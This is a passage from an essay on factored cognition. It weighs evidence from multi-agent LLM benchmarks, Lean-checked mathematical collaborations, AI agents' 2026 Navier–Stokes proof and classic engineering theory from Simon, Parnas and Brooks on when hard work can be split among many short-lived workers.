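One of the command-line tasks was to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. The right settings for building the game depended on how the processor arranged its memory, but the plan for splitting the task didn't account for this dependence. One agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the problem, while another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked. Groups of agents often got stuck like this on the programming tests. On the other tests, single agents more often stopped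 too early because they had lost track of a long record, a problem that splitting could address.

All the multi-agent systems could use at most four agents, and those agents could not delegate further. Loosening these limits lowered SAIGE's AgentIF-OneDay score from 71.8 to 64.0 with up to six agents, to 63.2 with up to three levels of delegation, and to 56.8 with both. The tasks had 2.82 single links on average, enough to divide each into about four pieces, so extra agents had little left to divide.

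This makes it less likely that a tree twenty levels deep will beat a shallow one. But the tests didn't include a much larger task, which might have many more places where it could be split.

### What a hand-over note has to keep

If a worker passes on her complete context, the next worker can carry on exactly as she would have done. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, use this observation to prove that several agents can do whatever a single agent can, provided there is no limit on their hand-over notes. When notes are limited, each one removes clutter, but it may also remove something the next worker needs. They describe the trade-off with a formula:

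G = H(M|m) − βΔ

- M is everything in the previous worker's context, and m is the note she leaves.
- H(M|m) is the amount of information in M that nobody could recover from the note. It measures everything the note leaves out, whether useful or not.
- Δ is the amount of useful information that the note loses. Formally, Δ = I(M;Y|X) − I(m;Y|X), where Y is the right result for the next worker's subtask, X is what she already has to start from, and I is how much one thing reveals about another.
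- β is the weight on losing useful information, relative to the benefit of leaving things out. It is larger for stronger models.
- G is the gain from giving the next worker the note instead of the full context. Splitting helps when G is above zero.

Suppose a note leaves out 900 units of information, of which 30 would have been useful. If β is 10, the gain is 900 − 10 × 30 = 600, so the note helps. If β is 40, the gain is 900 − 40 × 30 = −300, and the next worker would do better with the full record.

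A long record confuses a weak model, so a short note helps it a lot. A strong model can find what it needs in the long record, so the note helps it little and leaves out details it could have used well. This is why Yu and colleagues expect stronger models to gain less from splitting. They never measured β, so the formula explains only the direction of the effect, not its size.

A note can also contain everything the next worker needs but leave out something a later worker needs. In the museum example, the date is enough for whoever chooses the museum. If a third worker then chooses the picnic spot, she needs the number of members, which the first note left out.

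### The same subtasks with and without notes

To test the formula, Yu and colleagues ran the same subtasks in the same order, either with a single agent that kept the full record throughout or with separate agents that passed short notes. The table shows how many points out of 100 the agents gained or lost by using notes.

| Task | What the notes had to carry | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
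|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) | Where the object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Filling a table with facts (WideSearch) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Planning a trip, common-sense checks (TravelPlanner) | A little about each stage | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Details of the products seen so far | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Using office software (WorkBench) | Exact names, times and ID numbers | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
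| Planning a trip, fixed requirements (TravelPlanner) | Facts about the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The strongest model gained the least, or nearly the least, when the notes were easy to write, and it lost 23 points on the fixed requirements for trips. One of these requirements is to keep the whole trip within a budget, and the total cost depends on every booking.

The formula also implies that the weakest model should gain most, but that model gained very little on either trip-planning measure, probably because it could barely do the task at all. As an ordinary single agent, it never met the fixed requirements. Yu and colleagues also used their own judgment to decide how much the notes for each task had to hold, so the grouping of tasks is partly subjective.

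Some of the gains from splitting look smaller when the comparison is with an ordinary single agent that can choose its own order of work. On ALFWorld, the weakest model succeeded in 36.6% of tasks as a single agent and 54.5% when the work was split among separate agents. The strongest model did about as well either way, with 90.3% as a single agent and 89.5% with separate agents. Giving the strongest model the list of subtasks but keeping everything in one context lowered its success rate to 70.9%, so a plan that suits separate agents can hinder a single agent that does well without it.

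The researchers also removed useful facts from the notes, and the strongest model did not always lose the most. Without the object's location and condition, it lost 5.2 points on ALFWorld, while the other two models lost 1.5 each. In online shopping, however, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 points and the strongest model only 1.0.

### Financial analysis and crafting

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, team arrangement and benchmark, across six benchmarks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team and gave each the same total budget for reasoning. Relative to the single agent, the teams' average results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on a planning task. The average over all benchmarks and teams was 0.3% worse.

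On financial analysis, single agents succeeded in 34.9% of tasks, and teams led by a manager succeeded in 63.1%. In one example, one agent read news about regulation, another searched company filings, and a third looked at the effects on the company's operations. The manager then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and examined less material.

The planning task was PlanCraft, in which an agent makes objects in the game Minecraft. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team of three, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and the third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents were unnecessary but still used part of the budget.

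Single agents succeeded in 56.8% of PlanCraft tasks. The 70% drop is for teams whose agents worked separately and whose answers the system joined without comparing them. These teams succeeded in 17.0% of tasks. Teams with a manager reached 28.2%, and the best kind of team reached 34.6%. The strict order of the steps, to which Kim and colleagues attribute the losses, can't be the whole explanation, because the moves in the Towers of Hanoi also have a strict order and MAKER split them successfully. In the diorite example, at least, the team divided work that was too small to be worth dividing.

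Several agents can investigate a company at the same time, whereas one agent can make a wall in PlanCraft in three actions. This explains the contrast between the two benchmarks better than difficulty does, because the researchers rated them almost equally complex, at 0.41 for financial analysis and 0.42 for PlanCraft on a scale from 0 to 1.

The single agents also had more room to improve on financial analysis. Kim and colleagues found that gains tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in their two software and command-line tests. But one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded in 62.9% of office tasks. After adjusting for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the researchers treat the statistical effect behind the threshold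 as a tendency, not a confirmed finding. Limited room for improvement can explain why a team gains nothing, but not why its success rate falls from 57% to 17%.

From these results, the researchers built a formula that estimates an agent system's success rate from the model's ability, the task and the team. It accounted for only about 37% of the variation in scores on combinations held back for testing, or 41% with a different measure of ability. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of those combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark not used to build it, so someone with a new kind of task would still have to try both ways.

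### Keeping one line of work together

Computer-use agents operate a desktop by clicking and typing, each on its own virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. They can easily send each other text and files, but nothing can merge the state of two running machines, such as their open tabs and half-filled forms. In *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore keep everything that depends on this state in one line of work, which they call the spine. Other agents gather information on separate machines, hand it over as text or files, and then discard those machines.

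In one task, the agents had to plan a camper-van trip in Iceland and leave the route map open at the end. An older multi-agent method gave the last agent a machine with the campground pages open and discarded the one with the map, so the agent had to rebuild the route. The new method put the map, from the start, on the machine that would be kept until the end.

The researchers compared the two methods on 200 long web tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

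| Model | Single agent | Older multi-agent method | Spine and branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0 | 28.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.0 | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

The strongest model of the three got worse with the older method but gained 12 points when the split kept dependent work together. So a strong model can benefit from splitting, though this one gained less than the weaker two and a poor split hurt it more. Some of these gains may come from extra work. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the spine-and-branch system averaged 170 actions per task, while the single agent averaged 74.

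Zhang and colleagues also tried OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks. They judged that only about 18% of these were worth splitting, because the rest lacked independent parts big enough to justify another agent. On 19 tasks that were worth splitting, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.17 out of 1, but the agents fully completed only one.

On 65 tasks that a planner had split without applying this test, the average score fell from 0.22 to 0.16. Almost all of the loss came from 21 runs that timed out. In the other 44, splitting made practically no difference. The planner had sometimes started another agent just to read a PDF, which took only a few steps. The 18% figure describes one set of desktop tasks and depends on the overhead of starting another agent, so it is weak evidence of the share of thinking that people could split.

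### When the worker lacks a fact

Some failures happen because a worker can't tell which of several situations she is in. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a limit for such cases. Suppose k situations look identical to her, each has at least one right action, and no action is right in more than one of them. If she gets no further information, her chance of acting rightly is at most 1/k in at least one of those situations.

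The proof is short. Because the situations look the same, she chooses each action with the same probability in all of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that she chooses an action that is right in situation i. No action counts towards more than one of these probabilities, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1

and the smallest of them can't be more than 1/k. The same holds for a group that argues or votes, if nobody in it can tell the situations apart.

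The theorem limits her success in the worst case, but her average can be much higher. If one of three situations occurs 90% of the time, she can always act as if she were in that one. She will then be right 90% of the time overall, but always wrong in the other two situations.

The limit also doesn't apply if one action is right in every situation. The baker's lawyer can't tell whether she owns her oven or rents it, but he could write a clause about rented equipment that does no harm if she owns the oven. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good contract, although he still has to think of the clause.

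Heng tested the limit with logs of 60 events, in which three teams made, undid and reapplied changes to one setting. The model, GPT-6 Sol, had to say which change was in force. It got all 40 tasks right when it could see the whole log. When Heng hid the last event, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 out of 40 right, whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Splitting the work between a planner and a checker gave 13 right, and a majority vote among five answers gave 13 out of 39. After Heng added one sentence naming the current change, the model again got all 40 right.

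In a related experiment, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6 out of 80 right when the event was hidden, far fewer than guessing would give. In 76 of the 80 tasks, it assumed the hidden event had changed nothing. A short-lived worker may likewise fill a gap in her notes with the most natural assumption without realising she has guessed.

In factored cognition, somebody in the group often has the missing fact, as the baker does about her lease. Heng treats this as a failure of communication within the group, not an impossibility. Very few questions may be needed to fix it. If ten situations look alike, one yes-or-no answer raises the limit from 1/10 to 1/5, and four answers can identify the right one. This supports Christiano's decision to let workers in strong HCH hold conversations, but a worker still has to realise that she should ask.

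### Parts that agree in pairs

Global coherence means that the parts fit together into a working whole, beyond each being right by itself. It can fail even when workers compare their results with each other. In an example from Heng, a designer gives the length of a beam in millimetres, a fabricator converts it to inches, and a cost estimator converts it to metres. If the fabricator divides by 25 instead of 25.4, a beam of 1 metre becomes 1.016 metres. The error is easy to miss at any one hand-over, but comparing the first length with the last reveals it.

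Database researchers showed decades ago that checking parts in pairs is enough to ensure they all agree if the connections between them form a tree, with no loops. If there is a loop, parts that agree in pairs can still conflict as a whole. Yuan and colleagues cut a task only at single links, which always leaves the pieces connected as a tree, so their rule also makes the result easier to check.

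A shared limit is harder to handle, because every worker's choices affect it. Heng describes a team of three agents that could run at most 20 commands between them. In all five runs, the team went over the limit. When the agents were shown a running total, four of the five runs still went over. All the runs stayed within the limit only when the software refused the 21st command. A group of short-lived workers would also need a person or a piece of software to keep the total and refuse work that would exceed the limit.

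### How far this applies to people

The mathematical results apply to people as much as to AI agents. Nobody can reliably choose the right action when situations that look the same need different actions, and a note can't give the next worker more useful information than its writer had.

The proof about unlimited notes is less useful to a person with ten minutes, because she may not have time to read them all, as happened in Relay. In the formula's terms, she resembles a weak model, however clever she is, because clutter hinders her so much. Strangers also have to explain more to each other than copies of a model do, because the copies share everything they learned in training.

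The comparisons between single agents and teams are weaker evidence about factored cognition. In all of them, one agent could attempt the whole task, so when a team did no better, splitting was unnecessary but may still have been possible. Factored cognition is meant for tasks that no single worker has time to finish. To test it, researchers would have to give each agent too little time or context for the whole task and see whether a large group could complete it.

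The graph of a task also depends on how someone chooses to do it. If the club first asked how many people were coming and put the answer at the top of every note, the picnic would cause no trouble. But someone who knows more than one piece of the task has to arrange this, as with LaToza and colleagues' programmers. In SAIGE, the agent that decided where to cut had the full record of its work so far, which a short-lived worker wouldn't have.

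## Mathematics: checking proofs and finding them

Mathematicians can often write down everything that one worker needs to know about another's part. A lemma, which is a small result used to prove a bigger one, has an exact statement. One person can prove it without knowing what it is for, and others can then use it knowing only what it states. The baker and her lawyer couldn't divide their work this way, because any fact about the bakery might have mattered to their contract. Even Wentworth was much more optimistic about splitting mathematics than about splitting real-world problems.

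### How strangers can share a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from accepted rules and earlier results, and that the proof ends in exactly the statement it was meant to prove. Players in Relay had to trust the code they inherited or spend their turns checking it, but someone who inherits a lemma in Lean has to do neither. Mistakes also don't build up, because Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone can rely on it.

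Most Lean projects start from a proof that mathematicians already know. The organisers write a blueprint, which breaks the proof into lemmas and shows which of them depend on which. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers shared the work on one such proof, of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao posted lists of open tasks online, volunteers claimed them, and he recorded who was doing what. The participants spent much of the first few days settling how to express entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in Lean. A correct lemma proved with one definition could have been useless to someone using another.

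The volunteers could work separately because somebody already understood the whole proof and had divided it. LaToza and colleagues' programmers had the same advantage.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, is a harder test of splitting because nobody knew the answers in advance. It concerns operations, which combine two things to give a third, as addition does with numbers. The participants listed the 4,694 simplest laws an operation might obey, each using the operation at most four times. They wanted to know, for every pair of laws, whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

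Some of these take only a minute. For example, suppose the operation ◇ satisfies the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z. Then any two combinations, such as y ◇ z and v ◇ w, both equal x ◇ x, so they equal each other. The law therefore implies another law, that every combination gives the same result.

One counterexample is enough to show that a law does not imply another. For instance, let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y in rock-paper-scissors. The order makes no difference, so rock ◇ paper and paper ◇ rock are both paper. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. So the result of an operation can depend on how three things are grouped even if it never depends on the order of two.

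Someone can settle a question like this without knowing about the other 22 million, and one counterexample often settles many questions. A computer search through all the operations on sets of two, three or four elements found 524 that together disproved about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Of the 8.2 million true ones, only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed from those. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

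More than fifty people took part. A contributor claimed a task by leaving a comment, and the software prevented anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When she submitted her work, Lean checked the proofs and a maintainer reviewed the rest. She could concentrate on one technique and a few implications without understanding what anyone else was doing. Many of the informal proofs people suggested contained significant errors, but Lean would not accept a proof that contained them.

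The maintainers did need an overview. Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Someone also had to create the tasks, review the definitions, and notice if a faulty program was producing false conjectures that would waste people's time. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior researchers on a large experiment, who have to understand the big picture and a fair amount of the detail. They also recommend having enough maintainers from the start. Participants in this project developed some theory that Lean's standard library already contained, and by the time they noticed, they didn't think it worth replacing.

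Participants answered the project's last question in April 2025, and by then the work no longer looked like a collection of small tasks. About two dozen of the false implications each needed a delicate construction designed for that case alone. The hardest took several months to refute and write up, and several people contributed to the final proof of just over 4,000 lines. In a version of the project limited to finite operations, participants could not settle one implication and its mirror image.

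A crowd can split discovery as well as checking, at least when the goal is itself a long list of exact questions. The organisers chose this goal partly because it suited a crowd. The search for methods was harder to plan fully in advance, and progress came when somebody found an idea that settled a whole class of questions. A later contributor brought in one useful theory that the first participants hadn't known. Unlike short-lived workers, contributors could also spend weeks learning a technique and come back with a better idea.

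### A proof by a hundred specialists

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether very large groups could do mathematics together. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes him as accepting that some problems suit this approach, including the classification of finite simple groups.

In mathematics, a group can describe a set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces that make up all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers make up the whole numbers. The classification is a complete list of them, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills more than ten thousand pages in several hundred articles.

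In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finishing the classification of the finite simple groups. The programme divided the possible groups into cases, so a specialist could work on one case and know what she had to prove. Gorenstein kept track of what remained across the whole effort. The specialists had trained for years, but most didn't need to know the details of every other case.

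In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete. He believed Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, one of the most difficult cases. Mason had written about 800 pages on them, but the manuscript was unfinished and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

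The programme had separated this case from the others well enough that two people could complete it twenty years later without changing the list of groups. The mistake was in reporting the case as finished, and other mathematicians accepted that report because checking 800 pages of specialist work takes so long. A Lean project would have shown that part of the proof was missing.

### Many people on one problem

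Gowers was more interested in problems that do not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks. In February 2009 he invited readers of his blog to work on one together. The project, called Polymath1, aimed to find a new proof of part of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

The theorem is about lines in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The cells are all the strings of a certain length made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. A line comes from a pattern such as 1\*3\*, where replacing both stars with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the line 1131, 1232 and 1333. The theorem is that for any percentage, however small, if the strings are long enough, you can't pick that percentage of them without including a complete line. Mathematicians had already proved this with advanced methods from another field, but Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorial arguments, which deal directly with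 such patterns.

Gowers asked people to show their thinking as they went, and discouraged them from going away to do calculations on paper. He did not hand out subtasks. Barany (2010) explains that the project deliberately departed from online collaborations that divide work into more or less independent pieces.

Within about six weeks, the group found a proof of the full theorem by a different route from the one Gowers had suggested. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, reports more than a thousand mathematical comments. He also reports notable contributions from 23 people, according to the project's timeline, which he considered only a rough guide. A few days in, Gowers said that, compared with normal research, the process was like driving a car instead of pushing it. He had expected dozens of contributors, but "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

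Nielsen's *On scaling up the Polymath project* quotes Gowers's later explanation that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". Gowers wasn't sure whether this was true of every large mathematical collaboration or only of the way he had organised this one. Tao, who took a leading part, had suggested at the start that the project was not so different in principle from ordinary research. The later paper by Bolan, Tao and colleagues adds that a Polymath project needs people to review and combine the contributions, which would have been impossible with 22 million statements.

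Part of the difficulty was how much people had to read. Nielsen argued that as more people join a conversation, each spends more time following it, until they have no time left for the problem. He guessed that Polymath1 was near this limit, and already beyond it for some people who wanted to join. Relay players who needed all ten minutes to read the notes reached the same limit much sooner.

Nielsen thought that open-source software projects avoid some of this because a newcomer can read the current code without reading the arguments that led to it, and can pick a job of limited scope from a public list of bugs. The Equational Theories Project later gave mathematicians a similar shared store of checked proofs and a list of tasks. But it already had its 22 million exact questions, while Polymath1's participants had to work out which questions to ask.

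Polymath1 is only weak evidence that the theorem could not be split, because nobody tried to assign separate pieces. It does show that a small contribution need not be self-contained. Someone could write a useful comment in a few minutes, but only after following the argument for days or weeks.

### Could a group have Ramanujan's ideas?

The gap between checking and finding is widest when the person who has an idea can't explain where it came from. According to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, reasoning spelled out in words is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, and later mathematicians have verified most of them, but such reasoning might not have been able to produce them.

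This matters for Christiano's plan because he hoped a tree of workers could know everything known to an AI system it oversees, and understand why the system believes it. The essay calls this epistemic dominance. If an AI system proved theorems by something like Ramanujan's intuition, the workers would need to understand its hunches as well as check its proofs.

One reply is that legend has exaggerated the flashes of insight. In the puzzle about the houses, the totals match when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiply both sides by 8 and add 1, and this becomes

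(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, m² − 2y² = 1, with m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x. Mathematicians have long known that the continued fraction for the square root of 2 solves it. Stopping that fraction after more and more terms gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, is a solution m/y. For 577/408, n is 288 and x is 204, which answers the original puzzle. The commenter who made this point thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once. Continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work.

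The same commenter gives another example. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that he had come in a taxi numbered 1729, Ramanujan replied that this was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Ramanujan had already written this fact in a notebook, although his reply sounds like a sudden insight. Bruce Berndt, who worked through all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had thought out every step.

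This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it only partly helps Christiano's case. Anyone can follow the steps once they are on paper, but the commenter says a person needs hundreds or even thousands of hours in one area of mathematics to see immediately which steps to take. A human worker with fifteen minutes doesn't have that experience. A language model that learned about Pell's equation in training wouldn't need those hours for this puzzle, though it might for a subject nobody has developed yet.

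Another commenter thought that a tree of workers might take the AI system apart, learn why its hunches succeed, and then reason in the same way. Christiano assumed that a tree could fully understand a computation of size N with k × N work, where k is fairly small. The doubt was that untangling an obscure algorithm might require new theory, and the work could grow much faster than N. For example, if it grew as N², understanding a computation of a million steps would take a trillion steps.

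Someone else suggested that the tree could treat any computation it can't understand within its budget as suspect. This might be safer, but the group would have to give up discoveries that came from such hunches, which may be the most valuable ones.

### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group with about 10,000 AI agents working at once finished the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

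The groups made parallel attempts, with some sharing of results. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Agents could message only members of their own group. Later, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

OpenAI had also tried easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from.

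OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents in the winning group shared the work. Some may have proved separate lemmas, or thousands may have tried much the same thing. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. These totals are only a slight clue to how they worked, but they evidently did a lot between messages.

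The total averages 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. That is far more than a short-lived worker would write, unless the software kept restarting the agents with an empty context. So the result is strong evidence that a large group of AI agents can make a major discovery, but weak evidence that they can do so when each agent sees only a small piece of the problem.

The agents also built on important human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists had relied on computer simulations to look for a singularity. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that didn't use simulations. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that contained a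 singularity.

The force behind each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the result didn't meet the conditions of the prize problem. Similarly, adding infinitely many smooth waves, each finer than the one before, can produce a curve so jagged that it has no definite slope anywhere. The failure in the combined force was one of global coherence, and a worker who checked the layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

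Quanta Magazine describes the remaining task as building a similar series of layers with a smooth combined force. The agents did this, so AI can now do difficult work on how parts fit together. Their Euler proof went further because it needs no outside force, whereas Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 result on Euler used a messy one. But two people who had worked on the subject for years found the general approach by departing from what nearly everyone else was doing. No comparable success supports Ought's suggestion that workers could treat the choice of approach as one more question.

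A rival team's work makes it harder to say how much the agents did by themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for about a year with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

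Checking the Navier–Stokes proof took less time than finding it. Once the proof existed, GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found it, wrote and verified the Lean version in 17 hours. A simple program can check that version step by step.

### Other proofs from 2026

According to Quanta Magazine, language models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, had been producing proofs in many areas of mathematics since the start of the summer, often with Lean versions. If one model solved a hard problem while keeping all of it in its context, this would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. But a model can also write subproblems for itself or pass them to copies, and a Lean proof shows that the result is correct but doesn't show how the model found it.

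## Engineering: modules, interfaces and overall design

Engineers divide very large designs among hundreds or thousands of people, although they have nothing like Lean to confirm that each part is right. This is good evidence that people can split hard work outside mathematics, but somebody first has to choose the pieces. Between 1962 and 1975, three writers set out the classic theory of how to choose them.

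### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and each man has to put down his work to answer. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora has designed his watches so that ten parts make a stable unit, ten units make a larger one, and ten of those make a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

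Let p be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part. To finish an assembly of n parts, he has to add n parts in a row without a call. On average, the number of parts he handles before he manages this is

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

If p is 0.01, Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Hora is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000 because it counted only about half the parts Hora handles. If the phone rings a tenth as often, Hora is about 1.5 times as fast.

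Running out of time interrupts a short-lived worker as the phone call interrupts Hora. Stable units help because the next worker can use a finished unit without knowing how it was made. A checked lemma is such a unit, but the half-debugged programs in Relay were not. However, the hardest step is finding a design that divides into units of ten parts, and Hora already has one when the story begins.

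Simon's other example is a thief searching for the combination to a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If he tries combinations blindly, he will need about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he will need only about 500, and ten thieves could take one dial each. Without the clicks, they could divide up the combinations, but none of them could solve a part of the problem separately.

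Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other only weakly. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through some overall quantity. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room will even out in hours, but those of different rooms will take days. After the first few hours, someone studying how heat moves between rooms needs only one thermometer in each room.

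Simon observed that such systems are common in nature and in organisations, though they are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. He argued that complex things form much faster if they can form in stable stages, so the ones that can are the ones that exist. Existing systems are therefore a biased sample for judging how easily a new problem will split. He noted an exception in economics, where household consumption has strong links to most industries. The budget in the trip-planning experiments by Yu and colleagues caused similar trouble because every booking affected it.

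### Dividing a program by its decisions

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that two reasonable ways of dividing the same program can have very different results. His program makes an index in which readers can look up a title by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then sorts all the versions alphabetically. For *Brave New World* and *Animal Farm*, the index would be:

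- Animal Farm
- Brave New World
- Farm Animal
- New World Brave
- World Brave New

The obvious division follows the order of the work. One part reads the titles, another rotates them, another sorts them, another prints the index, and a small control program runs the others in turn. Based on small experiments, Parnas thought most programmers would choose roughly this division.

His alternative was to have each part hide a design decision from the rest. A new part stores the titles, and the others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of title five, without depending on how it stores them. The table shows which parts a programmer has to rewrite when a decision changes.

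| Decision that might change | Division by steps | Division by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping all the titles in memory | Every part | Storage |
| Packing four letters into each unit of memory | Every part | Storage |
| Recording where each rotated title starts instead of storing it in full | Rotating, sorting and printing | Rotating |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

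Dividing by decisions also lets people start working separately much sooner. If the program is divided by steps, the groups first have to agree on how the titles and tables will be stored in memory, which is a large part of the job. Under Parnas's division, they only need to agree on what each part provides to the others. CrowdForge also divided its articles by steps, which is why so much depended on the outline.

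To divide a program this way, someone has to foresee which decisions might change. Parnas himself didn't entirely manage it. He specified the order in which the rotating part should list its results, which he called a design error because it ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. A good programmer could write that program in a week or two, so a worker with fifteen minutes is unlikely to do better on a large one. His evidence was also limited to class projects, some earlier designs and his own judgment about which version was easier to understand.

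### Why more people can make a project later

*The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) draws on Fred Brooks's time in charge of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in reaping wheat. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

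Suppose each pair of people has to talk for an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have a total of 310 hours a week left for other work. Twenty have 420, but thirty have only 330, and 41 have none.

New people also need training. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months remain for five people with one month left, so the job is still late. The manager also has to divide the work again among five people. Brooks summed this up in what is now known as Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes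 it later."

HCH avoids part of this problem because each worker deals only with the person who asked her a question and the people she asks. A tree of 100 workers has 99 connections instead of 4,950. Brooks also recommended dividing labour to reduce communication, but he thought a tree was a "barely passable approximation" to the network of communication a project needs. Companies therefore add committees and task forces that cut across departments. In strong HCH, workers can do something similar by passing each other pointers, provided they know whom to ask.

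### The case for one mind

Brooks thought a design should above all follow a single set of ideas, even if this meant leaving out good features. The design therefore had to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". Many people could still build it. He separated the architecture, which is everything the user has to know, from the implementation, which is how it works inside. The architecture of a clock, for example, is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned to read one clock can read another with different machinery.

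For OS/360, Brooks had to decide who would write the detailed description of what the software would do. The manager of architecture said his ten people could do it well in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of a programming group had 150 people, who would otherwise have little to do, and said they could finish on time with the architects coordinating. The architecture manager predicted that the programmers would also be three months late and would produce a much worse result. Brooks gave the job to the 150, and the prediction came true. He estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

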